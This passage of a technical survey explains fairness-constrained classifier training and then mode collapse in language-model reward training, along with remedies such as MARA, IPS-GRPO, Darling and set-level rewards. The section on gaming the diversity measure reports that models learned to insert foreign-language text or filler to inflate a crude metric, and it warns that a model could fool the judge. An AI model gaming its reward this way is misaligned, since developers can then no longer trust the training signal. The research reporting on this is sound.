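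The program trains a classifier on the weighted data, measures the acceptance rates, raises the penalties for the constraints that the classifier broke, and repeats. The number of rounds it may need grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. Training requires data on people's group membership, but the finished classifier doesn't need it as an input. It can use other features that correlate with group membership.

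The method requires each group's rate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate, so two groups can differ by as much as $2\varepsilon$, twice the limit the user enters, if one is $\varepsilon$ above the overall rate and the other is $\varepsilon$ below. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-reduction software, warns users about this.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of about 8,000 to 60,000 records each, predicting high income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and having a prestigious occupation. Most of the methods they compared could remove much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger for occupations. Their own method did at least as well as the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. An older approach that reweights the data once, before training, was accurate but often left a substantial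 disparity. Its weights can't be adjusted to the trained model's rates.

### Rates move in steps

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each of which follows the slope of the objective. An acceptance rate has no useful slope because it stays constant until an applicant's score crosses the decision threshold, and then it jumps. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, moving a score from 0.43 to 0.44 changes neither the decision nor the rate.

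Developers therefore replace the rate with a smooth proxy, such as the average score. But a proxy can miss a large gap between the groups' actual rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while 60% of group B scores 1 and the rest score 0. Both groups average 0.6, so the proxy shows no gap. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the model accepts all of group A and 60% of group B.

Cotter and colleagues noticed that only one of the two training steps needs a slope. The step that adjusts the model needs the slope to find which direction reduces the gap, so it uses the proxy. The step that updates the penalty weight needs only the size of the gap, which can be measured by counting actual decisions. In the example above, the true gap of 40 points would keep raising the penalty weight even though the proxy showed no gap. They prove that a version of this procedure comes close to meeting the true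 constraints, provided that the model-fitting step finds nearly the best model at each penalty weight, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

The researchers tested parity on a bank's marketing records. A linear model predicted who would sign up for a product, and the constraint was that no age group's rate of positive predictions exceed the overall rate by more than two percentage points. Without the constraint, the model's error rate on the test data was 9.4%, and the worst age group exceeded the limit by 1.5 points. When the proxy guided both the model's updates and the penalty for breaking the limit, training ended with a model that predicted nobody would sign up. Every group's rate was zero, and the error rate was 11.4%. When the true rate set the penalty instead, and the researchers picked the best model seen during training, the error rate was 9.3% and every group was within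 the limit.

Much of that difference came from picking the best model, though. Picking the best model when the proxy was used for both steps gave an error rate of 9.6% and also kept the constraint within its limit. Across seven datasets with various constraints, Cotter and colleagues found inconclusive evidence that using the true rate improves test results. They still recommend using it to update the Lagrange multiplier, since it adds little overhead and using the proxy for both steps sometimes did notably worse.

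A constraint on rates also makes the penalty on one person's decision depend on everybody else's decisions. This complicates differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. The usual private training method caps each record's contribution separately and adds noise, but a rate doesn't split into separate contributions. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, get around this by adding up the model's predictions for each group and each possible decision in every small batch of data, then adding noise to those totals. The program can compute both the penalty and each record's contribution from the noisy totals.

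### When the game settles only on a mixture

Sometimes no single model closes the gap in approval rates. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 20 people in group A all have a 55% chance of repaying. When the multiplier on the parity constraint is near 0.05, the model approves 40 others from A and 50 people from B. Just below 0.05 it also approves all 20, which brings A's total to 60. Just above 0.05 it rejects them all, which leaves A at 40. The multiplier therefore keeps rising past 0.05 and falling back. But if the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the two models, group A's expected approval rate is 50%, the same as group B's.

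Neural networks can cause the same trouble for a different reason, which is that their objective may have no point where neither player can improve by changing its choice. Cotter and colleagues trained a small network to predict reoffending under a related constraint, and it swung back and forth between accuracy and fairness. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may get a bad model. A random mixture of models solves this in theory, and they prove that it never needs more than $m+1$ models for $m$ constraints, so two are enough for one constraint.

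Randomised decisions are hard to defend to the people they affect, since two identical applicants can get different answers. They also complicate testing. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that a popular fairness tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs, and traced this to the tool's random choices when applying its thresholds. A single model is often good enough. In Cotter and colleagues' main comparison, the best model from training was never worse than the mixture on both accuracy and fairness.

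### Moving the thresholds after training

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a simpler method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The developer trains a model for accuracy alone and then picks a separate acceptance threshold for each group. To get parity in the loan example, the lender would approve the top half of each group, which gives thresholds of 55% and 45%, the same as those from training with the constraint.

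That paper mainly addressed a different kind of fairness, error-rate parity, also known as equalized odds. It requires the approval rate among people who would repay to be the same in every group, and likewise the approval rate among people who would default. If the original model gives only a yes or no, the developer chooses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision, and approves people at random with those probabilities. Finding the four that cause the fewest mistakes is a small linear programming problem.

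Group thresholds require a record of each person's group at decision time, which a lender may not have or may not be allowed to use. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) describes a way to adjust decisions without that record, using a second classifier that estimates group membership from other features.

Agarwal and colleagues found that thresholds removed nearly all the disparity but sometimes caused more mistakes than their own method at a similar level of disparity. Thresholds fared better in a much larger comparison, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), for which Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models in 11 tests, mostly on American census surveys. In each test they trained 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of model and fairness method, including Agarwal and colleagues' method. They took the most accurate model and moved its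 group thresholds to reach every level of error-rate parity. No other model did better at any level, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

Two features of the comparison explain the change. Earlier researchers had usually moved thresholds until error rates were exactly equal, while rival methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt compared methods at the same gap. Some rivals had also started from better models, so Cruz and Hardt removed the constraint from every trained model by resetting its thresholds for accuracy, a step they call unprocessing, and chose their starting model from the results. On three of the five main datasets, the model they chose had come from a fairness method. They argue that the fairness method had helped by producing more accurate scores, to which they could then apply thresholds.

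The comparison measured error-rate parity, so it isn't direct evidence about demographic parity. But the loan example suggests that the same explanation applies. When a model's estimates are accurate and include group membership, a pair of thresholds gives the best decisions at every trade-off between accuracy and parity, and more elaborate training can't improve on them. Estimates from tabular data are often close to that ideal. Images and text, which Cruz and Hardt didn't test, may be different. The advantage of correcting decisions after training may also extend to poorer data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found it the most reliable approach for models trained on synthetic records generated under differential privacy.

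Narla tested thresholds for demographic parity on data about loans, health care, bar exams and other subjects. In 14 combinations of model and dataset, the initial gap between groups was more than 20 points. The thresholds narrowed it in nine of them, or in 13 when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. In three of the four cases where the initial gap was under five points, the thresholds widened it. For one model of farm loans, it rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A developer should therefore measure the gap before trying to narrow it.

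### Exact equality and chosen rates

Most theory for constrained training covers limits, such as a gap of at most two points between groups, so developers who want equality approximate it with a small tolerance. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to exact equality. The update to the constraint's Lagrange multiplier barely changes. It adds the gap, scaled by a step size, to the multiplier, which may now be negative, so one multiplier can push a group's rate up or down.

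The proof for exact equality needs stronger assumptions than the proof for a limit. Any error breaks an exact equality, whereas a tolerance lets a developer aim for the middle of the permitted range and absorb small errors. Barthakur and Chamon therefore require that some model could still meet every constraint if the targets shifted slightly in any direction, and that the family of models be rich enough to come close to the ideal solution.

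They tested the method on COMPAS, a widely used dataset about reoffending, over ten random splits of the data. Requiring exact equality gave the smallest gap on average, about the same as allowing a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points. A tolerance of one point left a noticeably larger gap. Exact equality is also practical because nobody has to choose a tolerance. But equality on the training data doesn't guarantee equality on new people, and Yaghini and colleagues point out that exact equality is generally impossible under differential privacy.

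The same method can constrain each group's rate of positive predictions as well as the gap between groups. When Barthakur and Chamon required half of every group to receive a positive prediction, accuracy was the same as under ordinary parity and the gap was similar. Requiring a rate of 10% or 90% forced the model to give almost everyone the same prediction.

### Conflicts with other kinds of fairness

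If one group really repays more often than another, a useful model can't have both equal acceptance rates and equal error rates. Let $b$ be the share of a group that would repay. If the model approves a share $t$ of those people and a share $f$ of those who would default, the group's acceptance rate is $tb + f(1-b)$. Error-rate parity means that $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, so the gap in acceptance rates is

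$$r_A - r_B = (t-f)(b_A - b_B) .$$

When the repayment shares differ, the gap is zero only if $t=f$, which means the model approves people who will default at the same rate as people who will repay.

The formula also shows that the conflict between parity and equal error rates grows with the model's accuracy. In the loan example, 55% of group A and 45% of group B would repay, but the model is poor at telling who will. Before training for parity, it approved 71% of those who would repay in A and 53% in B. With equal acceptance rates, it approves 61% and 64%, so parity also brought the error rates much closer. A perfect forecaster would already have equal error rates of zero. To approve 50 of every 100 applicants in each group, it would have to reject five who would repay in A and approve five who would not in B.

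Parity also conflicts with calibration within groups, at least if the lender must use one threshold for everyone. Lowering every estimate in A by five points and raising every estimate in B by five would give both groups the same range, from 25% to 75%, and a shared threshold of 50% would accept half of each. But the estimates would then be wrong by five points. Separate thresholds avoid this error by leaving the estimates unchanged, but approved applicants from A would then repay 67.5% of the time on average, and those from B 57.5%. Dropping parity doesn't remove every conflict. Narla cites a 2017 proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that calibration and equal error rates generally can't both hold when outcomes differ between groups.

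Compromises between fairness definitions are still possible. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) tests a method that is designed to promote parity, equal error rates and equal reliability of positive predictions together. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that their own guarantees become empty when a developer combines contradictory definitions.

Supporters of parity can reply that the conflict assumes trustworthy records. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest data overstates how often that group reoffends, and equalizing error rates measured against those arrests would preserve the distortion. Cotter and colleagues point out that fairness goals based on labels are less compelling when the labels are suspect, and Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out of their comparison partly because of measurement bias. Parity doesn't depend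 on such labels, but training still uses them to decide whom to accept within each group. The constraint therefore corrects the groups' acceptance rates but not the ranking of people within each group.

### Gaps inside the groups

Equal rates for broad groups can conceal large differences within them. Suppose equal numbers of younger and older men and women apply, and a model accepts them at these rates:

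| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 40 and over | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| All ages | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model has parity by sex and by age separately, but younger men are four times as likely to get a loan as younger women. Kearns and colleagues (2018) named this problem fairness gerrymandering and built on an early version of Agarwal and colleagues' method to address combinations of attributes.

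In principle, a developer can add a constraint for every combination of attributes, and Yaghini and colleagues trained with as many as 18 subgroup constraints. But ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and most datasets have few people in many of them. Multicalibration has the same problem.

Tiny groups also distort the measurement. Narla's test data from COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, whose group could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. Thresholds seemed to widen one model's largest gap from 55 to 71 points when every group was included, but they narrowed it from 39 to 19 among groups of at least 30 people. Leaving out tiny groups makes the figure more reliable, but then nobody checks how the model treats the people in them.

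### Equal rates without equal care

Agarwal and colleagues repeat an objection from 2012 that a classifier can select carefully from one group, accept members of another at random, and still have equal acceptance rates. For example, a lender could approve the 50 best applicants from group A and 50 applicants from group B by lottery. Only 45% of those approved from B would repay, compared with 57.5% if the lender had chosen carefully from B, so the lender's records would make group B look worse than it is.

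Constrained training discourages selecting people in group B by lottery because it still counts mistakes in both groups. The lottery would cause 50 expected mistakes in group B, while careful selection would cause 37.5. This discouragement is weaker if group B is small, since its mistakes then hardly affect the total, or if the available features are weak predictors for its members. A developer can add a minimum accuracy for each group as a further rate constraint.

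Parity also doesn't specify what the overall prediction rate should be. In Narla's data on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the threshold adjustment, the ratio was 0.97. The tool did this by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4% overall, although only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from the tool's settings, which gave equal weight to accuracy on borrowers who defaulted and on those who repaid. Someone who checked only the ratio would conclude that the adjustment had helped poorer borrowers, but the model now flagged them more often than before.

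## Why does reward training narrow the range of outputs, and how do rewards for sets widen it?

A developer can train for parity by counting approvals in each group, but nobody can list in advance every good story or every way to solve a problem. Reward training tends to concentrate a model's outputs on a few of the acceptable ones, which researchers call mode collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, measured this in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In a test of variety, the model's average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.3 before reward training to 2.1 after training on quality alone. Researchers disagree about the cause, and their explanations lead to different fixes.

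### Small differences in reward

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy $\pi^*$ is again an exponential tilt of the base model $\pi_0$, with the reward $R$ divided by $\beta$ in the exponent. For any two outputs,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta} .$$

Suppose a request has two good answers, A and B, and the base model gives A 99 times as often as B. If both earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1, whatever the strength of the penalty. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.02, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, and the odds rise to about 14,700 to 1. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, which is also common, the factor is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$.

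GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that even perfect training would often produce a collapsed model, because the best policy under the usual settings favours a single kind of answer. They show that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty, the gaps between rewards, and the base model's probabilities. Many researchers had blamed the direction, because minimising the divergence one way tends to cover all the peaks of a target distribution, while minimising it the other way tends to pick one. Reversing the divergence changes the formula for the best policy, but equally good answers still keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model.

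With a $\beta$ of 0.02, B would become as common as A if it earned $0.02 \times \ln 99$, or about 0.092, more than A. The paper's repair, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives a bonus of this kind to every output whose reward passes a threshold. It takes the good output $z$ that has the highest probability under the base model, and sets the reward of each good output $y$ to

$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)} .$$

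In the best policy, this bonus cancels the differences in probability that the base model gives to good outputs, so they all become equally likely. MARA uses the base model's probabilities, which the training program already computes for the KL penalty, and needs no measure of diversity.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

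The benefit was smaller on open-ended requests. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.9 after ordinary training, and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. A separate measure of differences in meaning stayed below the base model's level. One likely reason is that the bonus evens out the probabilities of individual texts, not ideas, so an idea the model can word in many ways still gets a large share of the total probability.

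### Common answers grow faster

Another explanation concerns the path of training, not where it ends. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model that gives outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$. The advantage $a_i$ is that outcome's reward minus the model's current average reward. Simple gradient training on expected reward then changes the odds between two outcomes at the rate

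$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j .$$

The probabilities appear because training reinforces an answer only when the model produces it. Suppose A makes up 20% of outputs and B 10%, both earn 1, and all other outputs earn 0. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.7. The rate is $0.2 \times 0.7 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though B is just as good.

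This drift slows as the wrong answers disappear. Once A has 66% and B has 33%, the advantage is only 0.01 and the drift rate falls to about 0.003. The theorem also covers only expected reward, and adding a KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the base model's. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is too strong a claim for training with a substantial penalty.

One repair, IPS-GRPO, modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard method that draws several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. IPS-GRPO first divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. Suppose answers A and B both have a reward of 1, and A appears eight times in a group of 16 while B appears twice. Each A then gets a reward of 2 and each B gets 8, so the rewards for each answer total 16. In theory, training makes each outcome's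 share of the outputs proportional to its reward, so mediocre answers keep a share too. If one answer scores 1 and ten others score 0.5 each, the best answer makes up only a sixth of the outputs.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by seven. GRPO found both early in training but eventually went almost always to the one with more routes, while IPS-GRPO kept visiting both. The researchers also trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers are all known, such as finding every block structure that matches a view from above. The table gives the share of valid answers that each trained model found. FlowRL is an alternative method that trains a model to match a distribution in which better answers are more likely.

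| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

Both groups also tested their fixes on designing drug molecules, starting from the same standard method. MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method on each of two tasks, and IPS-GRPO found 29% more on one of them. On the other task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and the standard method found one. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, the standard method needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first hundred high-scoring molecules on that task, so the gap is probably due to an unusually weak baseline in the IPS-GRPO experiment.

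### When all right answers earn the same

Mathematics and programming tasks often use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy that gives only right answers then has the same average reward, whether it repeats one answer or covers them all. Adding a KL penalty makes one policy the best. As the penalty gets weaker, that policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed, called the filtered model. If the base model gives right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% and wrong answers 60%, the filtered model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%.

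The ideal result of training would therefore keep the base model's variety among right answers. Dymetman argues that collapse happens because practical models often can't represent the filtered distribution. With a weak penalty, even a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, and a model can easily gain accuracy by memorising a few right answers.

In a toy example, a "text" consists of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses the last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot directly make the ends match. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered base model would have given about 49% to the six correct texts other than 000, 111 and 222. When Dymetman let the model see both earlier symbols,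 training with a very weak penalty still collapsed, although starting from a solution found with a stronger penalty reduced the collapse.

GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula as Dymetman but judge its results differently. They consider it a failure if a 99-to-1 imbalance survives training, while Dymetman wants to preserve the imbalance as part of what the base model has learned. Preserving it makes sense if it reflects how natural or useful the answers are, but less sense if it is an accident of the training text.

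The formula also can't fully explain the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. Equal rewards should have left the base model's odds unchanged, so the runs that settled on one number probably narrowed further than the best policy would have. The faster growth of common answers could explain the extra narrowing. For stories and other outputs with graded scores, the exponential effect of small reward differences is enough to cause collapse.

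### Scoring outputs as a set

The repairs so far adjust each output's reward according to how common it is. A set-level reward instead goes to several outputs together. Hamid and colleagues draw $n$ outputs and score them with what they call a polychromic objective:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(y_i)\Big) \times d(y_1,\dots,y_n) .$$

Here $d$ measures the diversity of the set, and both factors lie between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, a varied set of useless outputs scores zero, and many copies of one excellent output also score poorly.

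Suppose $n=2$ and two equally good answers, A and B, each earn a reward of 1. Let $d$ be the number of different answers divided by $n$, the measure Orney and colleagues use.

| Outputs | Average reward | Diversity | Set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the model gives A with probability $p$, the expected score is $0.5 + p(1-p)$, which is highest at an even split. No fixed reward for single outputs has this effect.

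Suppose the model currently gives A 80% of the time, so a pair's expected score is 0.66. A mixed pair scores 0.34 above that, and a matching pair scores 0.16 below it. Each answer in a pair is credited with the full difference. Because most partners are A, an A usually lands in a matching pair and its average credit is −0.06, while a B usually lands in a mixed pair and its average credit is +0.24. Training therefore makes B more common until the two are equally common.

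### Shared credit and leave-one-out credit

Giving every member of a set the same credit can reward an output that did nothing useful. Suppose the only right answer is A, and the model gives A 80% of the time and a wrong answer, C, the other 20%. A pair of A's scores 0.5, and so does a mixed pair, because its higher diversity makes up for its lower average reward. A pair of C's scores 0. The expected score is 0.48, so both outputs in a mixed pair, including the wrong one, get a credit of +0.02.

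An output's leave-one-out credit is the set's score minus the score the set would have without that output. A alone scores 1 and C alone scores 0, so in the mixed pair A gets $0.5 - 0 = +0.5$ and C gets $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Averaged over all the pairs that the model might produce, the two rules give A the same lead over C, even though leave-one-out credit seems much fairer in the mixed pair.

| Rule | Average credit for A | Average credit for C | A's lead |
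|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +0.02 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

Only differences in credit between outputs affect the average update, because adding the same amount to every output's credit leaves that update unchanged. The rules give the same average update in general, since the score that the leave-one-out rule subtracts doesn't depend on the output receiving the credit. With plain gradient updates, the choice between the rules affects how noisy training is, but not which policy is best.

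Hamid et al. and Orney et al. define set reinforcement learning to exclude leave-one-out credit, which they say replaces a shared signal with individual ones. Practical training methods clip and rescale credit, so shared and leave-one-out credit could still lead to different models, but the papers' main experiments do not compare them.

Both papers describe an advantage of crediting unsuccessful outputs. A model that tries a new method on a hard problem may fail at first, and ordinary training would discourage the method before the model had learned to use it. With a set-level reward, a new but unsuccessful attempt can earn positive credit on average if it adds enough diversity to sets that also contain successes. A fixed bonus for novelty becomes less effective as the model improves. Orney and colleagues calculate that with a bonus of at most 0.5, a wrong answer can no longer earn positive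 credit once the model is right more than half the time.

### Mazes, stories and mathematics

Hamid and colleagues built the polychromic objective into PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that limits how far each update moves the policy. They tested it on small simulated agents that move between rooms, open doors and fetch objects. The agents learned from expert demonstrations, then trained on 50 fixed combinations of layout and instruction. At selected points along a route, the program restarted the agent eight times and scored sets of four attempts. Diversity was the share of attempts that visited different sets of rooms, or zero if they all visited the same ones. The table gives success rates and includes REINFORCE, a simpler training method, for comparison.

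| Task | Before reward training | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.2% | 80.2% |
| Pick up an object | 21.4% | 39.8% | 33.4% | 63.2% |
| Follow a sequence of instructions | 20.2% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| Complete mixed, difficult instructions | 20.6% | 33.4% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Cross four rooms | 70.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 92.4% |

Adding a bonus for rarely tried actions brought REINFORCE slightly above polychromic PPO on two tasks, the sequences and the four rooms. The methods differed more clearly in pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, when $k$ was large. REINFORCE and PPO then often solved fewer layouts than the agent did before reward training, while polychromic PPO usually solved as many or more.

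Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to writing with a method called Darling. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which of them mean essentially the same thing. Each response gets its own reward, which is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other responses that differ from it. The reward therefore depends on the whole group, but a bad response gets little reward however unusual it is. The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from conversations with a chatbot.

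| Model | Training | Distinct answers per prompt | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| | Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| 70 billion parameters | Before | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| | Quality only (GRPO) | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

Language models judged both measures of quality. Darling also skips GRPO's usual step of dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which accounts for part of its lead in quality. Without that step, quality-only training of the smaller model reached a 52.6% win rate, much closer to Darling's 55.2%, but the model still gave only 2.3 distinct answers. The gain in variety is therefore well supported, though its exact size is less certain because the test of variety and Darling's classifier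 rely on the same human judgements.

Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on mathematics, using a classifier that recognises equivalent solutions. On four sets of competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy was 26.9% with Darling, compared with 23.4% with GRPO. Given 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 61.0% of them at least once, compared with 53.4% with GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter model's gains were 1.9 and 10.2 percentage points.

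Orney and colleagues brought set-level rewards to language models with Poly-EPO. Poly-EPO draws eight responses to a problem and builds smaller sets from them. Eight responses make 70 sets of four, for example. Each response gets the average surplus of the sets that contain it. A second language model groups the responses by strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of distinct strategies in it divided by its size.

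Poly-EPO raised pass@$k$ by up to 20% on new problems when used to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The model trained with GRPO did worse than the untrained model with as few as 32 attempts per problem, and so did a model trained with GRPO plus a bonus for unusual strategies. During training, the number of strategies among the correct solutions rose under Poly-EPO, stayed flat under GRPO with the bonus and eventually fell under GRPO alone. The same judge model supplied Poly-EPO's reward and counted these strategies, so the pass@$k$ results are better evidence than the counts.

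*SPIRAL* (Ibn Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) uses no diversity measure. The model writes several independent solutions, then reads a set of them to produce a final answer. The set's reward is how often the final answer is right. Every solution in the set shares that reward, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to combine them. Two different attempts are valuable only if the final answer benefits from both. With the same amount of training compute, SPIRAL outperformed GRPO by up to 15% when the model could write and combine many solutions. When only one attempt had to succeed, SPIRAL used extra attempts up to 11 times as efficiently.

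### Training towards a chosen distribution

Distribution matching is an alternative to set-level rewards. Khalifa and colleagues used it to control the share of biographies about women, and researchers have since applied it to reasoning, with targets such as the filtered base model.

The direction in which developers measure KL divergence affects how varied a model's answers are. If a policy gives even one answer that the target never gives, its divergence from the target is infinite, and every ordinary language model sometimes gives a wrong answer. Developers can instead measure the divergence from the target to the policy. Missing a right answer then increases the divergence a lot, while giving some wrong ones increases it less. According to Dymetman, a co-author, Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) trained models with a range of measures between the two directions. Models trained with measures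 closer to the second direction gave more varied but somewhat less accurate answers.

The loss of accuracy can be large. In Dymetman's toy example, the limited model that best covered the filtered distribution was right only 39% of the time, slightly above the base model's 35%. KL-penalised reward training was right almost every time but mostly repeated one answer. Matching the filtered model also preserves a 99-to-1 imbalance between correct answers, so a developer who wants an even spread has to choose another target.

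FlowRL did slightly better than GRPO on one of the three kinds of HypoSpace puzzle and worse on the other two, but Sinha and colleagues, who ran the comparison, had developed a competing method. Set-level rewards require a definition of which differences between outputs count, but not a target distribution.

### Gaming the diversity measure

A model can raise a crude measure of diversity by adding meaningless differences. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing Darling's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other response. On mathematics problems, the model learned to insert text in other languages or remarks about the problem's difficulty. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% it reached without a diversity reward. The model trained with the classifier avoided this failure and reached 26.9%.

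In writing tasks, the damage was less obvious because quality scores didn't reveal it. Training with the word count matched Darling's quality scores but produced only 3.6 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 5.5 with the classifier.

Better measures of meaning can still miss what a user cares about. In one example, a user asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. But the user had asked for no reasons, and all four answers included them.

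Orney and colleagues warn that a model could also learn to fool the judge that groups its strategies. They instruct the judge to ignore tone and wording, which makes this harder but not impossible. SPIRAL has no diversity measure to exploit, but it needs a way to check the final answer, so it suits mathematics better than stories.

### What variety costs

More variety sometimes reduces quality slightly. Hamid and colleagues trained a small model to name triangles (three points all connected to one another) in graphs it had already learned about. PPO made more of the model's answers valid but left them less varied than before training. Polychromic PPO produced slightly fewer valid answers than PPO but many more different ones. On a set of hard prompts, Darling's win rate was 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for quality-only training, a difference within the margin of error.

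Developers could try to restore variety without changing the training by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Li and colleagues compared models over a range of temperatures and found that, at both model sizes, Darling combined quality and variety better than quality-only training did.

Comparing outputs also requires several responses to each prompt. With groups of four responses, IPS-GRPO found 17.6% of the valid causal graphs, little better than GRPO's 16.0%. The best result, 43.9%, came from groups of 16. Larger groups did not reliably help, partly because rare answers can receive extreme rewards. Sinha and colleagues limit those rewards by treating very rare outcomes as somewhat more common than they are, but the results still varied widely with the settings.

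Most of the extra work in set-level methods is judging the outputs. Polychromic PPO and the methods it was compared with were all limited to 136 attempts per round, so its advantage did not come from more data. However, it needs an environment that the program can restart from intermediate points. Poly-EPO removes that requirement and samples its eight responses the same way GRPO does, but a judge model has to read and group them all.

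### Questions with one right answer

A reward for variety can encourage mistakes when only one answer is acceptable. Suppose a developer scores sets of four with Orney and colleagues' measure, all right answers count as one strategy and every wrong answer counts as a new one. If the model is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

$$p - \tfrac{3}{4}p^2 ,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$. The best policy would be wrong a third of the time.

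Mathematics problems usually avoid this extreme because different methods can lead to the same answer. Poly-EPO's judge groups solutions by method, so a set of four correct solutions can still be diverse. On new problems, models trained with Poly-EPO gave final answers that agreed with one another less often than those from models trained with GRPO. But when Orney and colleagues took the most common answer among many attempts, Poly-EPO was at least as accurate as GRPO.

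Darling is safer for such questions because a wrong mathematical answer always earns zero, and its accuracy on single attempts improved. But if all eight responses are right and equivalent, each has zero diversity, so training on the group doesn't reinforce them. For a plain question of fact, where even the method doesn't vary, a developer should reward correctness alone.

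## Can a model reach a target distribution by instruction or by listing answers?

Set-level rewards and adjustable multipliers complicate training, so developers have tried simpler methods. Some state the target distribution in the prompt, but this often fails even when the model can describe the target correctly. Others ask for several answers at once, so that the whole distribution appears in one output and can be given a single score. This works better, but a model that writes good lists may still give the same answer every time someone asks for just one.

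### Stating the target in the prompt

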